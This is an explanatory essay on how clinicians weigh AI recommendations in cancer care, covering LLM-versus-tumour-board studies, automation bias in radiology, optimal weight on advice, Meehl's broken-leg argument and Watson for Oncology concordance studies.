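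### When outside oncologists grade the board too

Outside specialists can grade a tumor board's decisions alongside the AI's, instead of assuming the board is correct. *Evaluating Large Reasoning Models Versus Human Multidisciplinary Teams in Lung Cancer Decision-Making* (2026) used this approach on 100 consecutive cases from a hospital in Split, Croatia. GPT-5-Thinking and DeepSeek-v3-r1 wrote recommendations from the board's case documents. Two lung oncologists from other hospitals graded the board's decision and both models' recommendations from 1 to 5, without labels showing the source of each.

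GPT-5-Thinking averaged 4.90 on the first 50 cases and 4.79 on the rest, while the board averaged 4.14 and 4.34. Taken at face value, these scores mean the model gave better advice than a full team of specialists.

The grades can't support a reliable comparison between the model and the board, because the two oncologists disagreed too much about what a good decision looks like. Before they conferred, they gave the board's decision the same grade in only 31% of cases. Their weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and gives partial credit for near misses, was only 0.17. The comparison was also uneven, because the model's score was the average of separate grades for imaging, pathology and treatment advice, while the board received a single overall grade. According to the paper, a model's "full checklist" style may also score well on such scales.

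The worst answers are more informative than the average scores. GPT-5-Thinking gave 3 answers that scored 2 or less for treatment or overall usefulness, and DeepSeek gave 16. One answer recommended nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug, for a patient with a known aortic aneurysm and a blood clot, without discussing the risk to the blood vessels. Newer models have superseded both systems.

### Fifteen cases without an agreed answer

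The Red Journal, a radiation oncology journal, publishes "Gray Zone" cases, which describe real patients for whom guidelines and evidence give no clear answer. Several experts each recommend a treatment, and other specialists vote for the recommendation they prefer. Huang, Gomaa and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking ChatGPT-4 on a radiation oncology in-training exam*, gave ChatGPT-4 the 15 cases from 2022. In six of these cases, no recommendation won more than half of the votes.

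ChatGPT-4 first made its own recommendations, and one senior radiation oncologist graded them. They averaged 3.5 out of 4 for correctness, and the oncologist considered all of them clinically justifiable. In 12 cases, the model's answer also included a valuable point that none of the experts had mentioned, such as possible drug interactions in a patient with a liver transplant.

Two of the 15 answers contained invented information. One wrongly said that a woman's breast cancer had returned at its original site. *Exploring the Capabilities and Limitations of Large Language Models for Radiation Oncology* (Putz, Haderlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an answer that cited two trials as showing that the drug temozolomide helps patients with a slow-growing type of brain tumour. One trial had used different drugs, and the other had enrolled only patients with a more aggressive type. Physicians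 who disagreed about temozolomide could easily have taken that answer as settling the question.

Nobody set a correct answer for these cases, and Huang and colleagues say that no gold standard exists. A top grade meant that one specialist saw no mistakes. The experts' competing recommendations might all have earned that grade, so a top grade can't show that ChatGPT-4 would have been good at choosing between them.

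After making its own recommendation, ChatGPT-4 read the experts' recommendations and chose the one it considered most suitable. Its choices had received 25.0% of the specialists' votes on average, almost the same as the average expert recommendation (25.4%). The most popular recommendation in each case received about 55% on average. In the only case with a unanimous vote, ChatGPT-4 chose a recommendation that had received no votes. Judged by these votes, ChatGPT-4 chose between the experts about as well as someone picking at random, though popular recommendations can be wrong and there were only 15 cases.

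Huang and colleagues also let the model revise its recommendation after reading the experts' recommendations. Its average correctness score rose to 4.0 and it no longer made things up, but it contributed something new in only 5 cases, down from 12. Physicians who show a model their own opinions first may get a safer answer, but one that adds less to what they already know.

### GPT-5 and four judges

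The same Erlangen group repeated the exercise with a newer model and more judges. In *Benchmarking GPT-5 in Radiation Oncology*, Dinc, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5 for recommendations on 60 cases that they describe as having no single standard of care. Four senior radiation oncologists graded the recommendations, which averaged 3.24 out of 4 for correctness. The average was highest for intermediate-risk prostate cancer, at 3.83, and lowest for recurrent rectal cancer, at 2.33.

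The four oncologists' agreement on correctness was barely above chance (kappa 0.083). Kappa tends to be lower when most grades are high, so this doesn't mean they graded at random. But they also disagreed about which answers contained content the model had invented, which should be much easier to check than whether a treatment is right. They flagged invented content 24 times, each in a different case, so no two oncologists flagged the same answer.

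Some of the judges' disagreement was about medicine rather than grading. GPT-5 recommended treatment for a man with low-risk prostate cancer. Some judges called this overtreatment because guidelines also allow monitoring, while others accepted it because the patient had asked for treatment. Adding more judges would not settle this, because the right choice depends partly on what the patient wants.

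Newer models do better on questions that have an answer key. On the same radiation oncology exam, GPT-4 scored 78.8% and GPT-5 scored 92.8%. The two models can't be compared this way on disputed cases. GPT-5's 3.24 is lower than GPT-4's 3.5, but the cases and the judges were different, so the drop means very little. OpenAI has since released successors to GPT-5, and higher exam scores would not show that they settle disputes any better.

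### Pathologists who disagree about a grade

Tumour grading looks like a more promising place to test a tie-breaker, because everyone examines the same slide and chooses from a short list of grades. Specialists often disagree on the Gleason score, which describes how abnormal a prostate cancer looks under the microscope. In *Identification of areas of grading difficulties in prostate cancer* (2020), 23 specialists graded the same biopsies. An AI image reader also graded 87 of these cases, and in 36 of the 87, fewer than two thirds of the specialists agreed on a grade.

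The AI chose the panel's most common grade, which counted as the correct answer, in 22 of those 36 cases (61%). It graded higher in 8 and lower in 6, so it had no obvious tendency in either direction. A panel member picked at random would have matched the most common grade less than two thirds of the time, because no grade in these cases had more support than that. The AI therefore performed much like another specialist on the panel. Its grade could help two pathologists who disagree and have nobody else to ask, but this result gives them no reason to treat it as final.

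AI can also bring pathologists' grades closer to those of experts. In *Artificial intelligence assistance significantly improves Gleason grading of prostate biopsies by pathologists* (2020), 14 observers graded 160 biopsies with and without AI, and their agreement with an expert standard, measured by kappa, rose from 0.80 to 0.87 with AI. This is good evidence that the software can help people who grade less well than the experts, but much weaker evidence about cases on which the experts disagree.

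*Automated clear cell renal carcinoma grade classification with prognostic significance* (2019) compared grades with how long patients with kidney cancer lived, a standard that doesn't depend on pathologists' opinions. Among cases with conflicting grades, two pathologists who examined the same parts of the slides agreed only 48% of the time on a four-level scale. The second pathologist's grades had no detectable association with survival, so a second human opinion didn't obviously help. Survival is an imperfect standard because it also depends on treatment and other illnesses. It can show whose grades predict better across a group of patients, but not which grade was right for an individual patient.

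### What a proper test would need

In the tumour board comparisons described here, the board decided without seeing the machine's recommendation. The comparisons therefore can't show whether seeing it would have changed the board's decision, or whether any change would have been an improvement. The Split study states this limitation of its own results.

A randomised trial could address this if each physician first recorded an unassisted opinion, so that the researchers knew which cases were disputed. They could then randomly assign those cases to be discussed with or without the machine's recommendation. They would have to judge the results independently of the physicians' opinions, using a later biopsy or follow-up for a diagnosis, and survival, recurrence and side effects for a treatment.

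Such a trial would need far more disputed cases than the 15 and 36 in the tests above. Researchers would need about 200 disputes with known answers even to distinguish a machine that is right in 60% of them from a coin toss, assuming the usual statistical thresholds. If physicians disagree in 32% of cases, as in the earlier tie-break example, researchers would have to collect about 600 cases to find that many disputes. Measuring the effect on treatment would take more patients and several years of follow-up, and the hospital would probably be using a different model by then.

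## How clinicians weigh a recommendation against their own judgement

Unlike the tumour board comparisons, some experiments have shown clinicians the machine's recommendation and recorded how their decisions changed. If the decision is a number, such as a dose of radiation, researchers can measure the change as the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (assisted decision − unassisted decision) / (advice − unassisted decision)

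Suppose a radiation oncologist plans to give 2.0 gray (Gy, the unit of radiation dose) in each session, the software recommends 3.0 Gy, and she settles on 2.4 Gy. She has moved 0.4 Gy of the 1.0 Gy between her plan and the recommendation, so her weight on the advice is 0.4. The weight would be 0 if she had kept her own dose and 1 if she had adopted the software's. A negative weight means she moved away from the advice, and a weight above 1 means she went past it.

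The measure is unreliable when the oncologist's initial dose is close to the recommended one. If the software had recommended 2.1 and she had ended on 2.3, her weight would be 3, which makes a small adjustment look like heavy reliance on the advice. If it had recommended exactly 2.0, her initial dose, the formula would divide by zero. The measure also misses changes in confidence, since an oncologist who keeps her dose but feels surer of it gets the same weight as one who never looked at the advice. For a yes-or-no decision, a clinician who disagrees with the machine can only switch or keep her answer, so the weight in any one case is 0 or 1 and only the average over many cases is useful.

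### Radiation doses before and after advice

In adaptive radiotherapy, physicians check partway through treatment how the tumour and the healthy organs are responding, and then raise or lower the remaining dose. Niraula, Cuneo and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology*, studied how clinicians make this decision with help from a program called ARCliDS. Nine evaluators, a mix of physicians and residents, each chose doses for 8 lung cancer patients, and eight evaluators did the same for 9 liver cancer patients, which gave 72 decisions for each cancer. Four people evaluated both groups of patients.

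For each patient, the evaluator looked at the scans, the treatment plan and the clinical details, chose a dose per session for the rest of the treatment, and rated their confidence. The next page showed the dose that ARCliDS recommended, with a chart of how likely each possible dose was to control the tumour and to injure healthy tissue. The evaluator then chose a dose again, but could not revise the first one.

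The evaluators changed an average of 57% of their decisions for lung cancer and 47% for liver cancer, but individuals varied widely. In the lung cancer group, two evaluators changed none of their decisions, and at least one changed all of them.

One of the two clinicians who changed nothing commented that several high-quality trials had found no benefit from raising the dose in lung cancer, so "it's hard to have any confidence in these recommendations". In the liver cancer half, the same clinician cut a planned dose from 7 Gy to 4 Gy after ARCliDS recommended 4.2 Gy, which is a weight on advice of 1.07 (3.0 / 2.8). A weight of zero can therefore reflect a considered view of the medical evidence rather than hostility to software.

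The other evaluator who changed nothing gave ARCliDS the highest possible trust score for every patient. Perhaps the recommendations were already close to the doses this evaluator had chosen.

Across the whole group, evaluators tended to move more towards the recommended dose when it was further from their first choice. The correlation between distance and movement was 0.53 for lung cancer and 0.60 for liver cancer. Part of this is probably an artefact, because both quantities are calculated by subtracting the same unassisted dose. An evaluator who happens to pick an unusually high dose the first time will tend to start above the recommendation and pick a lower dose the second time, so the dose will seem to move towards the advice even if the evaluator ignored it. If the two doses and the recommendation were unrelated numbers with the same spread, the expected correlation would be 0.5. The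 artefact here is probably smaller, since the evaluators left about half of their doses unchanged, but measuring it would require a group that chose twice and got no advice.

Evaluators' final decisions were also closer to the recommendations they trusted more, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.70. This is partly true by definition, because two of the five points in the trust score came from agreeing with the recommended dose. Interviews may provide better evidence about trust. In *Rethinking the Role of AI with Physicians in Oncology*, Verma, Mlynar and colleagues (2023) interviewed 7 cancer imaging experts and found that their trust depended less on whether they accepted AI in general than on their experience of being able to challenge its results. The sample is tiny, but the finding is consistent with the evaluator who rejected the program's advice for one cancer and took it for the other.

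### Why closer agreement can mean larger errors

The evaluators' doses became more alike when they had the advice. Niraula and colleagues measured this with an intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in doses that comes from differences between patients rather than between evaluators. It rose from 0.10 to 0.20 for lung cancer and from 0.12 to 0.20 for liver cancer. Both figures are still low, and they are uncertain enough that the increases could be due to chance.

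Even a large increase in agreement would not show that the doses had improved, because clinicians who all move part of the way toward the same recommendation will agree more whether or not it is a good one. Suppose three oncologists choose 1.8, 2.2 and 3.0 Gy, the machine recommends 3.5, and each oncologist gives the advice a weight of 0.4. Their new doses are 2.48, 2.72 and 3.20 Gy, and the gap between the highest and lowest doses has shrunk from 1.2 to 0.72 Gy. But if the best dose was 2.2 Gy, their average error has grown from 0.4 to 0.6 Gy. Had the machine recommended 2.2 Gy instead, the gap would have shrunk by the same amount and the average error would have fallen to 0.24 Gy.

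Niraula and colleagues used the program's own predictions to calculate the chance that each dose would control the tumour without a serious complication. They had no correct dose to compare with, because each patient had received only one treatment and nobody knows how another would have worked. When evaluators changed a dose, this chance rose by an average of about 0.1 percentage points for lung cancer and 0.6 for liver cancer, though the median change for lung cancer was slightly negative. Gains this small, scored by the same software that gave the advice, are very weak evidence for the overall improvement that Niraula and colleagues see in the results.

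When evaluators changed a dose, they raised it about three quarters of the time for lung cancer and lowered it about three quarters of the time for liver cancer. This suggests that they were trying to control the tumour in lung cancer and to avoid injury in liver cancer.

Clinicians also seem to favour familiar doses. For liver cancer, evaluators were more confident the closer their dose was to the standard 10 Gy per session, and this correlation rose from 0.32 before the advice to 0.48 after it. For lung cancer, where the standard is 2 Gy, the correlations were too weak to distinguish from zero. An oncologist who feels safest near the standard dose would presumably need a better reason to accept an unusual recommendation than an ordinary one, but the experiment did not test this.

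All of these decisions concerned past patients, whose treatment could no longer change. The developers had also trained ARCliDS on these patients' data, so its recommendations were probably better than they would be for new patients.

### Choosing for a patient who will receive the treatment

A study from the Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto suggests that physicians' choice between a human-made treatment plan and a machine-made one depends a lot on whether a patient is waiting to be treated. In *Clinical integration of machine learning for curative-intent radiation treatment* (McIntosh, Conroy and colleagues, 2021), physicians compared two radiotherapy plans for the same prostate cancer patient, one made by people and one by a program that had learned from earlier plans, without knowing which was which. They did this for 50 past patients, and then for 50 patients who were about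 to receive whichever plan the physician chose.

| | Past patients (simulation) | Patients awaiting treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's plan judged acceptable | 92% | 86% |
| Machine's plan chosen over the human one | 83% | 61% |

The physicians' opinion of the machine's plans hardly changed, but they chose them much less often. They did not know which plans the machine had made, so prejudice against machines can't explain the drop unless they could recognise its plans by their appearance. Tom Purdie, one of the researchers, said in *AI-Generated Treatment Planning Algorithm Meets Real-World Medicine* (Borfitz, 2021) that when the two plans were of similar quality, physicians seemed to go back to the ones that looked like those they had used before.

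That interpretation is plausible, but it was made after the fact, and the two groups contained different patients. The study does show that simulation results can overstate how readily physicians will accept a machine's proposal, and Niraula and colleagues expect the same of their own results. It does not show that physicians made worse choices when the patient was real, since they may have looked at the case more carefully.

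The physicians chose between two finished plans and never made one themselves, so these percentages also don't measure how far a recommendation moved them from an unassisted decision.

### How much weight the advice deserves

Whether a weight of 0.4 is too high or too low depends on how accurate the clinician and the machine are, and on how far they make the same mistakes. For a numerical decision, standard statistics gives an answer. Call the typical size of the physician's errors *h*, the typical size of the machine's errors *m*, and the correlation between their errors *r*. If neither is consistently too high or too low, the weight that makes the final error smallest on average is

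best weight = (*h*² − *rhm*) / (*h*² + *m*² − 2*rhm*)

| Physician's typical error | Machine's typical error | Correlation of errors | Best weight on advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 Gy | 0.2 Gy | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 Gy | 0.2 Gy | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 Gy | 0.2 Gy | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 Gy | 0.4 Gy | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 Gy | 0.4 Gy | 0.5 | 0 |

A physician who is as accurate as the machine should move her estimate halfway towards the machine's. If she is twice as accurate and their errors are unrelated, she should still move a fifth of the way, because even a less accurate opinion contains some new information. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the machine's answer adds nothing to hers and she should ignore it. At that same correlation, a physician who is half as accurate as the machine should adopt its answer.

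Clinicians don't know how reliable the machine is for the patient in front of them, so they have to guess from experience, what the vendor has told them, and how convincing the answer looks. Experiments have found that clinicians can both overestimate and underestimate its reliability.

### When the advice is wrong

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) provide the clearest demonstration that clinicians rely too much on advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, they asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions falsely attributed to a new AI product. Each suggestion was a BI-RADS category, the standard grading of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to give the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

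| Radiologists | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists showed automation bias, meaning they accepted the AI's output without checking it enough and so repeated its errors. Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms the AI had misread wrong.

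The drop is measured between mammograms with correct suggestions and mammograms with wrong ones, so its size reflects both the help from good advice and the harm from bad advice. Readers would have made some of the mistakes without any suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, warns against applying the figures to everyday practice because the readers were responding to a simulated system.

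A later experiment suggests how the errors happen. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the share of cancers the typical radiologist found fell from 71% to 39% when the AI failed to mark them. Eye tracking showed that the radiologists also looked at these images less often and for less time. So part of the problem arises before radiologists weigh the AI's answer against their own judgement, because a radiologist who has stopped searching won't find evidence against that answer.

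*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* compared readers' judgements with and without AI, which the study of the simulated mammography product did not. Nine readers judged the same 20 brain scan cases both ways, looking for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall). In cases where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers dropped from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. This result is much more reassuring about experts than the mammography one, but 30 readings per group is a very small sample. A false mark may also be easier to dismiss than a missing one, because the reader knows where to look.

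A changed answer is not always a sign of automation bias. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents graded mammograms, saw the AI's output, and gave reasons for any revision. When they changed the grade, they said about equally often that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, which is the purpose of a second opinion, and that they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. Their weight on advice would have been zero in these cases because the grade stayed the same, yet they became more confident in a diagnosis for no reason they could identify in the image.

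Language models could worsen automation bias because they write fluently and sound certain even when they are wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this concern plausible but found no studies that tested it directly. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation that comes close, in which residents assessed breast images alongside a language model's cancer risk estimates, some of which were wrong. The researchers counted a response as automation bias whenever the resident gave the same wrong answer as the model. That count will include mistakes the residents would have made anyway, so it means little without unassisted answers to the same cases.

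### When clinicians make too little of good advice

Experiments that plant errors in the AI's advice can only show whether clinicians rely on it too much. To find out whether they also neglect good advice, researchers need a real system with its natural mix of right and wrong answers. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from past patients, with and without the predictions of an AI image reader. The analysis focuses on two findings, cloudy areas in the lung and abnormalities in or around the heart. The radiologists gave a probability for each finding and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up.

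The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so most of them could have improved by copying it. When they could see its prediction, the gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18.3%, which corresponds to a weight on advice of roughly 0.2. Their accuracy did not improve on average.

Only 16% of the participants thought the AI was inaccurate, so distrust is not an obvious explanation. Before starting, the participants had seen its performance figures and 50 worked examples. Some had a financial reward for accuracy, but the reward made no significant difference.

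Agarwal and colleagues explain the result with a model of how a radiologist should combine two sources of evidence. It uses odds instead of probabilities, so a probability of 20% becomes odds of 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. The radiologist starts with the odds from her own reading. The AI's prediction then has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely that prediction would be if the finding were present than if it were absent. For someone who reasons perfectly, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum, and the model allows for people who give either part the wrong weight:

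log(new odds) = *d* × log(own odds) + *b* × log(likelihood ratio)

In the model, *b* is the weight a radiologist gives the AI's prediction, and *d* is the weight she gives her own assessment. Both would be 1 if she reasoned perfectly, but in the best-fitting version *d* was 0.88 and *b* was only 0.26. If she thinks a finding is 20% likely and then sees a prediction with a likelihood ratio of 4, she should raise her estimate to 50%. With the estimated weights, she raises it to only about 30%. Agarwal and colleagues call this underweighting of the AI's prediction "automation neglect".

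Neglect alone would not make anyone worse off. A radiologist who adjusts their assessment in the right direction, but by too little, still gains something, as the analysis proves for the case where *d* is 1. To explain why the AI sometimes did harm, the model has to include another mistake, which is that radiologists treated the AI's prediction as if it were independent of their own reading.

When a radiologist and an AI read the same X-ray, their judgements are based on the same evidence, so the AI's recommendation is not an independent second opinion. Suppose a finding is present in 20% of patients, and a radiologist is 80% sure that a particular patient has it, while the AI puts the probability at 40%. On its own, the AI's figure would be evidence for the finding, because it is twice the usual rate. But the AI would normally give a much higher figure for an X-ray that looks so convincing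 to a radiologist, so its 40% may be evidence that she has misread the image. If she treats that figure as independent evidence, she will become more confident when she should become less confident.

According to the model, the radiologists risked moving in the wrong direction like this in 22.5% of their assessments, and the AI made them less accurate in those cases. In another 52.4%, they risked moving too far in the right direction, and they also lost accuracy on average. They gained accuracy in the remaining 25.1%. The gains were larger than the losses but less frequent, so the two roughly cancelled out.

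The AI's predictions helped when they indicated with high confidence that a finding was absent, and did harm when their confidence was low. They also helped radiologists who were uncertain, but harmed those who were already confident, often correctly, that nothing was there. When physicians disagree about a case, at least one of them is probably open to advice, but if the AI's confidence is also low, its prediction is the kind that did harm.

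Agarwal and colleagues conclude that until radiologists learn to avoid these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case either to the AI or to a radiologist working alone. Even when missing a finding would be very harmful, they calculate that a radiologist should read only about half of the cases, mostly without the AI. A hospital that followed this advice would decide beforehand whether to use the AI's opinion, based on the AI's confidence, instead of leaving that choice to the physician.

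I would be cautious about carrying this over to cancer care.

The answers counted as correct were the pooled opinions of five chest specialists, not confirmed diagnoses, and the AI was a 2019 model that was given only the X-ray. Other systems have done better. In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025), radiologists became more accurate, confident and consistent with AI support. This may be because the AI could often succeed where radiologists failed, so its answers overlapped less with what they already knew.

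In the chest X-ray experiment, 48% of the radiologists did improve with the AI, but neither their experience nor their accuracy without it reliably predicted who would. Self-knowledge may be a better predictor. Agarwal and colleagues cite Martin (2026), *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, which found larger gains among radiologists with a realistic idea of their own accuracy. That makes sense, since clinicians need to know how often they are wrong to decide how far to trust a machine over themselves.

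### Seeing the machine's answer first

When two physicians both see the machine's answer before they decide, they can no longer give independent opinions.

The earlier example of two physicians who are each right 80% of the time illustrates the harm. Working independently, they are both wrong in 4% of cases. Suppose that both see the answer of a machine that is also right 80% of the time, that each simply adopts it in half of the cases, and that their own errors are unrelated to the machine's. Each physician is still right 80% of the time. But when the machine is wrong, each is wrong with a probability of 60% (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), and both are wrong in 36% of those cases. Over all cases, the share in which they agree on a wrong answer doubles to 8%, so the hospital loses some of the disagreements that would have warned it of an error.

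Asking clinicians to decide first avoids this. But people who have committed to an answer may defend it, and so give less weight to good advice as well as bad.

Agarwal and colleagues used both arrangements. Some radiologists saw the AI's prediction as soon as they opened a case, and others read 50 cases without it before reading the same cases again with it. The second arrangement was designed to check the method rather than to compare the two orders, so it can't show which order is better for patients. It does suggest that deciding first isn't enough to make radiologists combine the two opinions well, because those in the belief-updating analysis had all read the same cases without AI at some point and still combined them badly.

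### After two years of routine use

Experiments last hours or weeks, but a hospital may use the same system for years. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced AI for finding pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung). At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged, but by the second year they rejected 12%. Some radiologists still rejected half of the flagged clots, while others accepted nearly all of them.

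The radiologists may have rejected the AI's recommendations less often over time because they learned that it was usually right, or because they stopped checking it so carefully. Patient mortality did not change, which is mildly reassuring, but mortality is not a sensitive measure of misread scans.

Routine use of AI could also erode the unassisted judgement it is meant to supplement. A radiologist who always reads scans with AI gets little practice at reading without it. If her own errors grow, she would be right, under the formula above, to give the AI's advice more weight, even as she becomes less able to notice when it is wrong. A hospital can't detect this decline from rejection rates. It would have to measure its radiologists' accuracy without AI before introducing the system, and then have them read some scans without it every year.

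## What the clinician knows that the machine does not, and the reverse

A radiologist reading a scan has much the same evidence as the software, but an oncologist choosing a treatment usually has more. She has watched the patient walk into the room, and she may know that his heart is weak, that nobody will pay for the newest drug, or that he hated his last chemotherapy and doesn't want another. The software's recommendation doesn't account for any of these facts that it wasn't given. This is the main reason for leaving the final decision to a clinician, and it is a good one as long as clinicians can tell which of their extra facts should change the decision.

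### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl, who compared clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas, illustrated the clinician's advantage with the example of a man who likes going to the cinema. A formula predicts from his habits that he will go this week. Anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should disregard the formula, because broken legs are too rare for the formula to include.

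In *Clinical versus actuarial judgment* (1989), Dawes, Faust and Meehl returned to the example. They accepted that a clinician who detects a rare fact can beat the formula, but overall accuracy was still higher when people simply followed the formula. The website CogSci Summaries quotes their explanation: "When operating freely, clinicians apparently identify too many 'exceptions'."

False exceptions can quickly cancel the gain from true ones. Suppose a machine gets a yes-or-no decision right for 800 of 1,000 patients. Thirty patients have the equivalent of a broken leg, and the machine is wrong about all of them. The physician notices every one, so her overrides gain 30 correct decisions. But she also overrides the machine for 70 patients she mistakenly thinks are exceptions. The machine is right about 82% of patients without a broken leg (800 / 970), so these 70 overrides reverse about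 58 correct decisions and fix about 12 wrong ones. Overall accuracy falls from 80% to about 78.5%. Her gains and losses would have balanced at about 46 false exceptions.

Meehl's 1954 review covered about 20 comparisons in which the clinician and the formula had the same information, and the clinicians never did better. Those comparisons could not show whether extra information helps clinicians. Sawyer's 1966 review added studies in which clinicians also had information that the formula lacked, such as interviews, and still found no evidence in their favour. This weakens the case for leaving decisions to clinicians because they know more. But much of this research concerned outcomes such as whether a prisoner would stay out of jail on parole, and an impression from an interview is much weaker evidence than a failing kidney.

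### Immunotherapy for a patient with an autoimmune disorder

Many immunotherapy drugs remove a brake on the immune system so that it attacks the tumour. In a person with an autoimmune disorder, the immune system already attacks healthy tissue, and the drug can make that worse. Chen and Gale use whether to give such a person the drug as an example of a decision with few data to guide it.

A woman with advanced lung cancer may also have rheumatoid arthritis. If the software receives only her tumour type, stage and test results, it may recommend immunotherapy as it would for anyone else with the same results. The oncologist knows about her arthritis and so has good reason to reconsider the recommendation before following it.

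If the patient's arthritis is in her file, the software can warn about it, but neither the software nor the oncologist has good statistics on patients like her. The oncologist can, however, find out how bad her last flare was, whether the disorder has ever affected more than her joints, and whether she would accept worse arthritis for a better chance of living longer.

Some invented numbers show how these pieces fit together. Say the drug raises the patient's chance of being alive in two years by 20 percentage points and carries a 30% risk of a severe flare. Let *w* be how bad a severe flare would be for her compared with dying within two years, so that *w* = 1 means equally bad. On these figures alone, the drug is worth taking if

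0.20 > 0.30 × *w*

which means that *w* must be below about 0.67. If the real risk of a flare is 50%, *w* must be below 0.4. Trials can supply the 20 points, at least for people without an autoimmune disorder. Nobody has a firm figure for the risk of a flare, and only the patient can supply *w*.

Chen and Gale suggest that AI could help by summarising the evidence and the medical records of similar people who received immunotherapy. This might give a more precise estimate of the risk of a flare, but the records are biased because oncologists presumably gave the drug mostly to patients whose disorder they considered mild enough. The records would therefore make the drug look safer than it is for the patients they turned away. Software could correct for this if the oncologists had written down their reasons, but not if they relied on things they never recorded.

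Chen and Gale also imagine software that questions the patient and analyses her earlier records to work out how much she values survival, comfort or time away from hospital, while a second program ranks the treatments accordingly. Asking her directly about these priorities seems useful, whether a clinician or a program does it. Inferring them from old records is riskier, because people may want something different once they have cancer.

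### What Watson for Oncology had to go on

IBM's discontinued Watson for Oncology advised physicians who had information of their own. Several hospitals compared its recommendations with their tumor boards' decisions, and some recorded why the two differed.

Watson needed someone to enter the patient's details. According to *Augmentation of a multidisciplinary team meeting with a clinical decision support system*, a study at Guy's Cancer Centre in London, the breast cancer module had fields for up to 270 facts about a patient, including other illnesses, organ function, tumour genetics and earlier treatments. It used a different subset for each case.

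*Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy* (Aikemu, Xue and colleagues, 2021) describes how Watson sorted treatments into three lists. "Recommended" treatments had strong supporting evidence. Treatments "for consideration" were reasonable alternatives that an oncologist might choose on clinical judgement. "Not recommended" treatments were unsafe for the patient or had strong evidence against them. Watson also listed doses and side effects for drugs.

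Aikemu and colleagues tested it on 250 patients with colorectal cancer at Ruijin Hospital in Shanghai in 2017 and early 2018. The hospital's multidisciplinary team and the doctors running Watson worked without seeing each other's recommendations. The team's choice was on one of Watson's first two lists in 91% of cases. This is a generous definition of concordance, since it counts a match even if Watson preferred something else. The rate was lowest for stage II rectal cancer, at 72%, but that group had only 18 patients. (The abstract gives 189 patients with rectal cancer, but the paper's table has 169, which is the number that adds up to 250.)

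The London study covered 213 women with breast cancer that had not spread to distant organs. Watson matched the specialists' agreed best practice in 85% of cases on the general plan, such as whether to give chemotherapy, but in only 70% on the specific treatment. A study at Manipal Hospitals in India covered 638 breast cancer patients. For the 514 whose cancer had not spread, Watson agreed with the board's original decisions in 79% of cases, according to The Hospitalist. Watson made its recommendations in 2016, up to three years after the board's decisions, so some mismatches may reflect only what oncologists had learned in between.

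The Shanghai and London studies give these reasons for departing from Watson:

| Reason | Example | Did Watson have the information? |
|---|---|---|
| Old age | The Shanghai team avoided chemotherapy in patients over 80 | Yes |
| Earlier treatment | Watson lacked details of what the patient had already received | No, until an update |
| Risk of relapse | Watson suggested observation after surgery for high-risk stage II cancers, against Chinese guidelines | Not all of it |
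| Local availability | Some treatments available in China were not in Watson | No |
| National practice | London gave carboplatin before surgery for one type of breast cancer | It had the patient's details but not the British practice |

Few of these disagreements arise because the clinician knows something about the patient that the software does not. Differences between British and American practice explain more than half of the London mismatches over specific treatments, and when the researchers counted those cases as matches, concordance rose from 70% to 89%. A hospital can account for such differences by adapting the software once, without knowing anything about individual patients.

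Watson had the patients' ages, but the Shanghai team interpreted them differently. The team asked for an age limit of 80 on chemotherapy after surgery, and Watson's trainers added one the same month. Yet Aikemu and colleagues also write that physicians should rigorously assess the health of patients this old before deciding on chemotherapy. Clinicians can recognise an 82-year-old who is fit enough for treatment, and a fixed limit removes that advantage.

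Concordance in Shanghai rose over time in most treatment groups, partly because the team kept sending corrections to Watson's trainers. The rise shows that the trainers used the corrections, but not that the advice got better for patients.

Patients' wishes are missing from the list. The Shanghai study excluded people who refused guideline treatment, along with anyone whose records lacked the tumour information that Watson required. Its 91% figure therefore comes from patients whose physicians had unusually little reason to override Watson. Patients' wishes may be the best reason for having a clinician decide, and the Watson studies are weak evidence about them.

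The London researchers then proposed that some patients could skip the board's discussion. They built a short decision tree that sent 40% of cases to Watson for a general plan, based mostly on cancer stage, age and tumour type. Watson matched the specialists in every one of those cases, but the researchers checked the tree on the same 213 patients they had used to build it. The tree also leaves out other illnesses and the patient's wishes. A woman with a stage I tumour and severe heart disease would go straight to Watson, so someone who had met her would still need to look at the result.

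### Decisions that changed after the board saw Watson's output

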